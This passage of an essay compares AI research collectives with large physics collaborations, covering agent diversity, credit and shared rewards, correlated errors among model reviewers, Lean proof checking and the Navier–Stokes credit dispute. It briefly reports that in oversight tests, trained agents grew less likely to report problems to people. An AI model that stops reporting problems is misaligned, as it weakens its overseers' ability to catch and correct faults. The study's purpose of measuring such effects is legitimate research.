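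The type of message mattered too. In a packing problem, where a critic can see that a solution is overweight and suggest removing an item, mixed teams that exchanged criticism found a valid solution in all ten attempts, while single-model teams did so in two of ten. On a number problem where mistakes were hard to find, the mixed teams failed all ten attempts and the single-model teams succeeded in six of ten. Ann and colleagues suggest that agents might stay more varied if they shared scores, short descriptions or causes of failure instead of whole solutions, but they haven't tested this.

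### Giving copies different roles

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs research with several copies of one model. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Rules about what the agents may share are a central part of the system. A leader agent gives each researcher a role made up of a research orientation (the kinds of hypotheses to pursue), a collection of knowledge and a set of written procedures. The model's weights never change, so the copies specialise through their context.

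Each researcher works on the entire task, so the roles spread effort over different approaches instead of dividing the task into parts. The leader may pass an unsolved problem to only one other researcher, which stops the whole team from chasing the same uncertain explanation. The leader can send findings supported by evidence to any researcher who might use them, and recipients are instructed to check that a finding applies to their own work before adopting it.

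To find out whether this helps, Zhou and colleagues ran teams of four agents that either worked independently, shared experience, or shared experience and had different roles. The teams had to speed up four kernels, which are small programs that do heavy calculations on a graphics chip. The researchers tested each arrangement with two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna failed to produce a correct program for one kernel under all three arrangements, which left seven comparisons. The table gives the kernels' running times for the independent agents and how much longer or shorter they were for the other teams.

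| Model | Kernel | Independent agents | Sharing only | Sharing and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | L1P63 | 5.200 ms | −9.0% | −10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | L2P71 | 0.338 ms | −13.0% | −25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | L3P10 | 8.815 ms | −16.3% | −27.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | L3P19 | 0.482 ms | −0.6% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | L1P63 | 11.944 ms | +30.9% | −12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | L2P71 | 0.523 ms | +13.4% | −25.0% |
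| GPT-5.6 Luna | L3P19 | 1.766 ms | −10.6% | −20.3% |

Sharing alone helped Astra every time but slowed Luna's programs on two of three kernels. Teams with both sharing and roles came first in all seven comparisons. If the three arrangements were equally good and each result were independent, one chosen in advance would come first in all seven only about once in 2,200 attempts, so the ranking is unlikely to be pure luck. The size of each gap is much less certain, because Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs.

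It is unclear whether the agents did better because they explored different ideas. A role includes knowledge and procedures that might help an agent even if all four agents had the same ones. Zhou and colleagues did not test four agents with the same good role, or four with different roles but no sharing, and either test would have helped to separate these explanations. They say that their comparisons do not isolate the effect of each mechanism or measure how different the agents' research directions were.

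The full system also did better than a single agent on all six measures. But on the kernels, for instance, the single agent had one hour while each researcher in the system had its own hour, so the result does not show that several agents use computing power more efficiently than one. A test with four agents also does not show how many distinct roles a laboratory could usefully invent for four thousand agents.

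### Training copies to differ

Trammell thinks that investment in fine-tuning and in continual learning, where a model keeps learning after its initial training, should eventually allow AI teams to become more varied than human ones, because artificial neural networks are much easier to alter than human brains. For example, a laboratory could let one group of copies learn only from experiments on new model designs and another only from experiments on training data, and keep their weights separate for months. It could also reward a group for useful ideas that no other group had suggested.

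Trammell gives no measurements to support this prediction. Useless variety is easy to produce, since a badly trained model will often disagree with the others. Bohr was valuable because he disagreed with Einstein and was also an excellent physicist, so a laboratory would have to change a model's judgement without making it worse. Copies of the same model would also still share its original training, and perhaps any gaps in it.

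Training copies to differ would also make them harder to coordinate. Groups that had spent months learning different things would have to explain their thinking to one another, much as physicists from different institutes do. A forecast should not assume that a million copies can both coordinate as easily as identical workers and have the range of ideas of a million different scientists.

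## What does credit do in big science, and would AI researchers need a substitute?

A scientist's career depends on others knowing what she has done, and hiring committees and funding agencies judge that mostly by papers. This works well enough for a paper with three authors, but not for the ATLAS Higgs paper, which lists 2,932 in alphabetical order. A doctoral student who spent three years on the statistical analysis would have the same line on her CV as a physicist who spent three years calibrating one layer of the detector. The Nobel committee had a similar problem, because at most three people can share a science prize. The 2013 physics prize went to François Englert and Peter Higgs, theorists who had predicted the particle in 1964, and no experimenter at CERN received a share.

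Collaborations therefore keep a second, less public record. Small groups document the analysis behind each paper in internal notes under their own names. A few members present the results at conferences, and outsiders treat the choice of speaker as a sign of who mattered, since thousands of others could have given the same talk. Senior physicists write letters explaining what a candidate did. Much of this record depends on colleagues' goodwill, and a committee from another field may not know how to interpret it, but it lets several thousand people sign one paper and still have separate reputations.

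### Why a race for credit can help

Credit also affects which problems people choose and how they work on them. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and could either study it with X-rays or build models of it. If they all agree that one method is more promising, they may all choose it, even though the group would be more likely to succeed if a few of them used the other.

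A small example with invented numbers shows how a prize changes this. Ten scientists can work on approach A, which has a 60 per cent chance of being the right one, or approach B, which has a 30 per cent chance. At most one of them is right. If n people work on the right approach, they find the answer with probability n/(n + 1), so one person succeeds half the time and nine people succeed nine times in ten. Whoever finds the answer gets all the credit, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to be that person. With a people on A and b on B, the group's chance of success is

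0.6 × a/(a + 1) + 0.3 × b/(b + 1).

Each person on A has a 0.6/(a + 1) chance of the prize, and each person on B has a 0.3/(b + 1) chance.

| People on A | People on B | Group's chance of success | Prize chance, each person on A | Prize chance, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54.5% | 5.5% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 69.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 73.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
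| 6 | 4 | 75.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 75.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

If all ten back the approach they think is right, they choose A and succeed 54.5 per cent of the time. But a scientist who wants the prize has a 5.5 per cent chance of winning it on A and a 15 per cent chance alone on B, so she moves. That raises the group's chance to 69 per cent, whether or not she cares about the group. Others follow until seven people are on A and three on B. They stop there because another person moving to B would cut her own chance from 7.5 to 6 per cent. The group's chance is then 75.0 per cent, and the best possible is 75.4 per cent.

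Kitcher concluded that scientists with selfish motives could divide their labour better than high-minded ones who all followed the evidence to the same method. A high-minded scientist would also move to a less crowded method if she asked where she could add most. The prize matters because it leads scientists who never ask that question to behave almost as if they had.

Science also gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and a rival who was a week behind gets very little. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explained this rule by pointing out that a second discovery brings society little extra benefit. Suppose approach A succeeds 80 per cent of the time, B succeeds 40 per cent of the time independently of A, and A is always faster. B then matters only if A fails, so it adds 8 percentage points (0.4 × 0.2) to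 the chance of an answer. If every successful team earned a reward, B would look half as attractive as A, but if only the first team earns one, B looks a tenth as attractive, which matches the 8 points it adds to A's 80.

Both arguments assume that scientists roughly know the odds and can change approach freely. A physicist who has spent ten years on one technique cannot switch just because the rival field has become less crowded. A race for priority also gives people reasons to hide partial results and to publish before checking their work.

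### Research without careers

Copies of an AI model have no reputations to gain, so none of them has an incentive to work on approach B. If each copy works on whatever it thinks is most promising, the collective stays in the top row of the table unless somebody assigns some copies to other approaches.

Competition for publications does little to spread ATLAS members over rival designs, because their names go on the same papers whichever sensor they work on. Boards and project leaders allocate the work instead. Competition for priority is mainly between collaborations, such as ATLAS and CMS, which announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day. A collective of AI researchers inside one laboratory is therefore in much the same position as the members of one collaboration, except that its managers can give orders.

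A planner that knew the true odds in the example would put six copies on A and four on B, and do very slightly better than the race. More realistically, the planner would be mistaken. Suppose it believes that A has an 85 per cent chance of being right and B only 5 per cent. It would then put nine copies on A and one on B, which gives the group a true chance of success of 69 per cent. Ten prize-seekers with the same mistaken beliefs would all stay on A, because each would expect a 7.7 per cent chance of winning the prize there and only 2.5 per cent if it worked alone on B. The planner therefore hedges better than prize-seekers who share its mistake.

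However, human scientists seldom all make the same estimate. Some will rate B more highly than their colleagues do and work on it without anyone's permission. Copies of one model are less likely to disagree, so a laboratory would have to deliberately set aside a share of its computing for unpopular approaches.

A laboratory that uses AI researchers avoids some of the problems that ambition causes. Trammell points out that AI models will presumably not be tempted to leave and start competitors, and says that some models of economic growth suggest this would help technological development tremendously. A firm gains less from training a researcher or making a discovery if the researcher may take the knowledge elsewhere, and it may keep staff ignorant of one another's projects to limit the damage. With AI researchers, it could brief every copy on everything relevant. The gain to one firm may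 be a loss to others, though, because good methods spread through an industry partly when people change jobs.

Copies also have no reason to withhold a result until they can publish it. But having no reason to withhold results does not guarantee sharing, as Yadav and colleagues showed with their revenue game.

### Credit in training

Rewards do shape what copies do, but mostly during reinforcement learning, before anyone puts them to work. When nine agents produce one result, the developers have to decide how much of the score to attribute to each, which machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. This kind of credit is unrelated to fame, but the Higgs paper raises a similar problem, because it is hard to tell how much each author contributed.

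One way to avoid deciding which agent earned a reward is to train only one of them. Zarov and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K2.5, another model that can direct a team, trained only the agent in charge and kept the worker agents' weights fixed. They did so because it was unclear which agent had earned the reward, and because training all the agents together was unstable.

Zarov and colleagues chose to reward every agent equally. Their software could have recorded rewards separately for each agent, since different agents take the actions that score points. Instead, they added up the team's rewards, calculated how much better or worse the attempt had gone than expected, and applied that one number to every token any agent had written. In a successful attempt, a pointless message is strengthened as much as the decisive line of code.

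This can still work because the pointless message will turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so its effect cancels out over many attempts, while a habit that helps will appear more often in successes. The other agents do add noise, though. If every agent adds the same amount of random variation to the score, the computing needed to detect the effect of one agent's habit grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. That seems to be manageable with nine agents. The average score on 16 sets of test tasks, over all the team sizes Zarov and colleagues tried, rose from 46.3 per cent before this training to 51.8 per cent after 200 steps. They also cite earlier work on cooperative AI systems, in which agents trained only on a team reward did as well as agents trained with methods that assign credit individually.

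The result shows that a shared reward is enough for a team of nine to improve. We don't know whether individual credit would have worked better, because the experiment did not include a version with it. In a group of 10,000, one agent would have little influence on a shared score, so a developer might have to split the group into teams with separate scores, which could give those teams a reason to compete.

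### Do shared rewards make copies cooperative?

An agent whose reward equals its team's reward gains nothing from holding back, so one might expect training with this reward to make a model steadily more cooperative. Zarov and colleagues tested this with games that economists use to study collective action.

In a typical public-goods game, four players each have 10 coins and choose how many to put into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 20. A player who keeps her coins while the other three give theirs ends up with 25. Avalon-M1-Mini's contributions fell from 81 per cent to 31 per cent during training and later only partly recovered. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

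The model also became less cooperative in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. If a share of the stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, hunting the stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 75 per cent sure that the other will join in. The model chose the stag 98 per cent of the time early in training and 56 per cent later.

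The fall in the public-goods game may be less worrying than it looks, because the model may simply have become better at working out what the rules reward. The players have separate payoffs, and each earns the most by keeping the coins. In a research team with one shared score, the same skill would lead the model to contribute. This explanation fits the stag hunt less well, because two players who trust each other do best by hunting the stag. Two agents on a research team face a similar choice when they could either redesign a program together, which is worthless unless both finish, or each make a small improvement that is certain to work. A model that has become cautious in the game might also prefer the small improvements.

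Neither game can show how often that would happen, because the players have no project to finish, no shared files and no colleague reviewing their work. An Avalon-M1 team has all of these, as well as a chief executive who can dismiss a specialist. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation did not improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement, which is enough to reject the idea that copies ignore incentives. A laboratory that ranked its copies individually, or made groups of them bid for computing power, might bring back some of the hoarding it had hoped to avoid.

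Another set of tests suggests that useful behaviour can fade if training never rewards it. In three scenarios about oversight, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of the scenarios they became less likely to report problems to people as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because no reward depended on reporting to people outside the team, although their experiments do not isolate the cause.

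### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

Credit still matters to the careers of the people around a collective. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof set off a bitter argument about how much the work of its 10,000 agents owed to two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. They had published their own results about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI accepts that they were first to the result on the Euler equations with an outside force, but claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

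Buckmaster's case rests on the timing and the method. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he and Alpöge obtained their Euler result on 15 August by building on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. He says almost nobody else was following that approach. Word of their progress then reached OpenAI, and within days its agents had a proof that also relied on a smooth outside force. Buckmaster says the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout the project, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone.

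He also objects to what followed in private calls on 6 September. By his account, OpenAI first proposed that the pair publish their Euler result and OpenAI publish the Navier–Stokes result a day later. It then suggested that he alone write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. He says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked for Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, to be left out as an author. When Buckmaster said he would go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat and declined both offers.

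TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's account. He says OpenAI contacted the pair to recognise their priority, believing the two had also solved Navier–Stokes. He denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says the discussion was about making Buckmaster lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of that rewrite. He apologised for the career remark and says he withdrew it at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him.

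OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI went further a day later, calling it impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. That period would cover the breakthrough in August but not the pair's earlier drafts, since they had been working for most of a year. Whether OpenAI could have trained on those drafts depends partly on the kind of account they used. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the company does not train on business customers' data by default, while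 people with personal accounts have to opt out.

Comparing the proofs does little to settle whether OpenAI used the pair's drafts. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck says its Euler proof is totally different. Using the drafts would explain the similarity, but the European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's strategy is also closely related to one proposed by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work OpenAI's paper cites. The agents could have found that strategy in their stored copy of the internet, and statement C of the official problem already points towards a smooth force. TNW says that no independent process has tested the competing accounts, and that OpenAI's agent logs would help if it released them.

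OpenAI undoubtedly took one thing from the pair, the rumour that a famous problem was within reach, and that rumour started its effort. Live Science quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that such rumours could now set off huge AI efforts before the original researchers have time to finish, and that mathematicians might respond by no longer sharing promising ideas. That would also hurt AI collectives, because although OpenAI's agents needed no credit, they relied on a published method whose inventors work in a profession that depends on credit.

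OpenAI's Euler paper, *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, lists only the company as its author, whereas ATLAS papers name their individual authors. OpenAI does not intend to claim the million-dollar prize for the Navier-Stokes problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute still has to decide who, if anyone, deserves it. According to Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), the institute will consider in particular whether the solution depends crucially on earlier findings.

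On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that a Navier–Stokes singularity can form without any outside force. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that they released it before they had finished editing because they feared others would be first. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted at the time that nobody outside the team had checked it. On the same day, Alpöge published a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, about the distribution of prime numbers. Specialists certified that proof by computer within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

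## How do large experiments check their results, and could copies check each other?

ATLAS can ask several thousand physicists to look for mistakes in a paper before it goes to a journal. An AI laboratory could assign as many copies to check a result, and the Avalon-M1 teams increasingly reviewed one another's work as training went on. But a check is useful only if the checker is likely to notice what the author missed, and copies with the same weights tend to miss the same mistakes.

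### How physicists check a discovery

A Higgs boson decays almost at once into other particles, such as a pair of photons. Collisions that don't produce a Higgs boson can also produce pairs of photons, so no single collision can prove that one was produced. Physicists calculate the mass that each pair's parent particle would have had, and look for a mass at which there are more pairs than other processes would produce.

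Such an excess may be due to chance. Physicists express its size in standard deviations, which correspond to the probability that ordinary processes alone would produce an excess at least as large. The probability is about 1 in 740 at three standard deviations and 1 in 3.5 million at five, the field's usual threshold for claiming a discovery. The 2012 ATLAS paper, whose abstract Hoecker reproduces, reported 5.9 standard deviations, or a probability of 1.7 in a billion.

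These probabilities assume that physicists look in one place with one method. If they look in a hundred independent places, there is a 13 per cent chance of finding an excess of three standard deviations in at least one of them by luck. ATLAS had searched a wide range of masses, and allowing for this reduced its 5.9 standard deviations to about 5.1. Choices about the data can mislead in the same way. For example, a team has to decide how energetic a photon must be to count. If it tries twenty reasonable rules and keeps the one that gives the largest excess, it will exaggerate the evidence.

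Physicists therefore often fix the analysis before they look at the signal region, the range where the new particle would appear. They choose their rules using simulated collisions and real collisions outside that region. CMS did this with its 2012 data. CMS and ATLAS had both seen hints of a particle near 125 GeV in December 2011 (a proton's mass is just under 1 GeV), so anyone who adjusted the rules after seeing the new data would have known where they hoped to find an excess.

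Colleagues from outside the analysis also have to approve it. In ATLAS, a small editorial board of other members can demand further tests. The draft paper then goes to the whole collaboration, whose members usually have a week or two to comment on each version. For an ordinary paper, this review usually takes months, and sometimes more than a year. The Higgs result went much faster. ATLAS and CMS announced it on 4 July 2012, using data collected up to mid-June, and submitted their papers on 31 July. They had spent years preparing the methods, and the thousands of people who might have delayed the papers all wanted them published.

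As a check within its own data, ATLAS measured the new particle's mass separately from its decays into two photons and its decays into four electrons or muons. These measurements rely on partly different parts of the detector, and they gave slightly different masses. According to the paper, a single particle would produce a larger gap about 8 per cent of the time, so the difference was not alarming.

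The strongest check on the ATLAS result came from CMS, which reported a signal of 5.0 standard deviations at a mass of 125.3 GeV. ATLAS reported 126.0 GeV, and the two masses agree within the margins of error. CMS measures photons with crystals, while ATLAS uses liquid argon, so a fault in the argon system could not have produced an excess at the same mass in CMS. The two collaborations wrote their own analysis software and officially kept their results from each other until the announcement.

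Even so, two experiments can be wrong together. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS both reported a modest excess of photon pairs near 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it, but it disappeared in 2016 when the experiments had collected more data. Nobody had made a mistake, since random fluctuations will occasionally appear in the same place in two data sets. ATLAS and CMS also share an accelerator and much of the theory that predicts what ordinary collisions look like, so an error in either could affect both experiments' results.

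### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

OPERA, an experiment of about 160 physicists at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy, detected neutrinos that CERN sent through 730 kilometres of rock. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through almost everything. In September 2011 the collaboration announced that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which would contradict Einstein's theory of relativity. The result was based on about 16,000 neutrinos and had a significance of six standard deviations, slightly more than ATLAS had for the Higgs boson.

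The physicists had taken the usual precautions. They had analysed the data with out-of-date timing corrections and put in the correct ones only at the end, so that nobody could steer the analysis towards a particular answer. They checked the result for months, although a few members thought it too preliminary and kept their names off the paper. When critics suggested that the long pulses of neutrinos had distorted the timing, CERN sent much shorter ones. The 20 neutrinos that OPERA detected from these pulses again arrived about 60 nanoseconds early.

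The cause was a badly connected optical fibre, which delayed the satellite time signal to OPERA's main clock by about 70 nanoseconds and made the neutrinos appear early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. OPERA disclosed both in February 2012, five months after its announcement. Part of the evidence came from cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector. The times the two detectors recorded for these particles had drifted apart in 2008. In March another neighbouring detector, ICARUS, reported that seven neutrinos from the same beam had travelled at the speed of light, within its margin of error. Two of OPERA's leaders resigned that month after a divided vote of confidence.

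OPERA's error came mostly from its faulty clock system, not from chance. That system timed all 16,000 neutrinos, so collecting more of them made the wrong answer more precise. The test with short pulses used the same system. Seven neutrinos in another detector were better evidence than thousands in OPERA because their timing did not depend on the loose fibre.

The table compares the steps. The times are typical ones, and vary a great deal.

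| Step | Protection against flukes | Protection against shared mistakes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the analysis before opening the signal region | Strong, because nobody can choose the rules that give the largest excess | Weak, as OPERA's clock showed | Weeks to months of preparation |
| Review by colleagues outside the analysis | Some, if they ask for a proper count of everything the team tried | Some, if the mistake is visible in the documents | Months |
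| Comment by the whole collaboration | Little | Some, because a specialist in one component may recognise its faults | A week or two for each draft |
| More data from the same detector | Strong | None, if the fault is in the detector | Months to years |
| A second experiment with a different detector | Strong | Strong, except where the experiments share equipment or theory | Years to build, but little delay if it is already running |

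### Why a hundred reviewers may be worth three

A simple formula shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of extra reviewers. Suppose n reviewers each estimate something, such as how much a new training method improves a model, and the laboratory averages their estimates. Let v be the variance of each reviewer's error, meaning its average squared size. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the average is v/n, so 100 reviewers give a much better answer than one.

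Now suppose that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. When we add up all the estimates, the variance of the total has n terms equal to v and n(n − 1) terms equal to ρv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

A panel of m independent reviewers would have a variance of v/m. Setting these equal shows how many independent reviewers the panel is worth:

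m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one village, because those people are likely to give similar answers. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 reviewers are worth | 100 are worth | 10,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
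| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the first ten reviewers provide most of the benefit, and going from 100 to 10,000 adds almost nothing. A laboratory would improve its checking far more by reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 than by adding any number of copies.

The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the laboratory gives each estimate equal weight. It also covers only averaged estimates, but reviewers are often asked to find a fault instead. One good objection is enough for that, and the correlation alone then doesn't determine how much extra reviewers help.

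Suppose each reviewer misses half of all serious faults and the correlation is again 0.3. If all reviewers react identically to 30 per cent of faults and independently to the rest, 15 per cent of faults will get past even a hundred reviewers, and a thousand would do no better. If faults instead vary smoothly from easy to hard, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, about 8 per cent will get past ten reviewers and only 0.6 per cent will get past a hundred.

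Copies of one model could resemble either case. If the model lacks a concept needed to recognise a fault, every copy will miss it. If the fault is merely easy to overlook, a hundred copies reading different parts of the work may well find it. They will also raise more false alarms, and somebody has to decide which objections matter. If each copy independently objects to 5 per cent of sound papers, 99 per cent of sound papers will receive at least one objection from a panel of a hundred.

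### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used data from two public leaderboards, with 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm and 349 models answering about 12,000 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

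On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average pair of models chose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong, against a third expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

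These rates can't be used directly as ρ in the formula, because they describe only cases where both models are wrong. They may also overstate the problem. Multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong answer, so two people who didn't know the answer would also agree more often than chance. And when a leaderboard's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

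Another of the group's tests comes closer to measuring ρ. The group asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then compared the scores with its own ratings for 450 of the pairings. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. At that level, no panel of models would be worth more than about 1.5 independent reviewers. However, each model's error was calculated by subtracting a human score from the model's score, so any error in the human score appears in every model's error. If the human errors were as large as the models' and all the errors were unrelated, this effect alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. The true correlation could therefore be much lower than 0.65.

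Using models from different companies helps only a little. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and 7.6 points higher for two with the same underlying architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. If this pattern has continued, the best models from rival companies make more similar mistakes than their weaker predecessors did. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and did not test copies of one model against each other, but copies would presumably agree more than different models do.

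They also tested a model as the judge, marking other models against the answers of one company's best model. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the judge's own counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong where the judge's were wrong. A collective that used its own copies to judge new ideas would have the same difficulty with any idea that went beyond what the copies could recognise as good.

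Giving reviewers different tools and data may improve their checks more than giving them different model weights. A copy that reruns an experiment with its own code can contradict the original result even if the write-up would have persuaded it. In the packing problem that Ann and colleagues set their teams, criticism was useful because anyone could add up the items' weights. Fresh data help even more, since a thousand copies that read the same corrupt file would agree with each other and still be wrong, as OPERA's neutrino measurements did. But new data often require a new experiment, which takes much more work than rereading the old one.

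### What a machine has checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

In mathematics, copies can use a checker that doesn't share their habits of thought. Once someone has translated a proof into Lean, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Even if ten thousand agents all believed something false, the kernel would reject any proof that depended on it, so correlated errors can waste the agents' time without getting a false theorem past the check.

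John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that the translation GPT-6 Astra did in 17 hours would have taken people 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. This is only a blog's estimate, but it suggests why mathematicians seldom had their proofs checked this way before. Lean has also changed how they claim results. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that a Lean proof now works as a time stamp, so its owners can claim a theorem before they can explain it. Buckmaster held back one of his results because its Lean check had not finished.

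Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to check what was proved. Quanta Magazine describes the crucial part as making sure that the statement in Lean is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. Participants in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* mention that a proof can mislead if its author has changed the statement or added assumptions. One remedy they discuss is a standard file that contains only the target statement, so that everyone can compare a proof with the same text. A bug in Lean is also possible, but a reader's comment on Computational Complexity's post reports that people who know the system think a wrongly coded statement is more likely.

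The Navier–Stokes problem shows why matching the statements takes care. Under statement C of the official problem, as *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) summarises it, every smooth solution with bounded energy breaks down for some smooth starting flow and outside force. According to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), the main theorem in OpenAI's paper is that for any viscosity there is a smooth force and one particular smooth solution that starts from rest and whose speed grows without limit as time approaches 1. Getting from one solution to every solution requires showing that any other smooth solution with bounded energy would match this one until it broke down. Anyone relying on the Lean check has to read the file's final statement to see which of these claims it makes, and confirm that the file defines "smooth" and "bounded energy" as the official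 problem does.

The written paper needs a separate check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports on a study, published on 6 October, in which a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal, because the code appears to contain a genuine solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but does not show whether the argument in the paper works.

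Mathematicians have started working through that argument by hand. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote the part of OpenAI's paper that builds an approximate solution, a spiralling flow that nearly satisfies the equations. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematics, though they add a simpler model to explain the core of the vortex. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) covers the remaining step, which uses rapidly oscillating pulses to cancel most of the error in that solution. Because both papers start from OpenAI's written argument instead of its code, they cover the part that the Lean check may have left out.

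The official judgement on the proof will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, said the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute had still not ruled on the proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December. It said that its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and that an unhurried evaluation remains valuable. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a solution must appear in a qualifying journal and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny. The collective found its proof in 88 hours, so human acceptance will take at least about 200 times as long.

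Checking can go much faster if people prepare for it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how the Lean community quickly certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of code. Members ran several independent checking programs, some written in different programming languages, on an exported copy that could not carry malicious code. These programs serve the same purpose as a second detector, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

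Outsiders can't do any of this without the proof. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI claimed in October to have solved part of another Millennium problem, on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Research that no program can check

Most AI research ends in a claim such as "this training method makes models more honest", and no proof checker can confirm that the experiments tested it fairly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents do research without such a check. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personalities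 that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model is given data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments, and could hand work to subagents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

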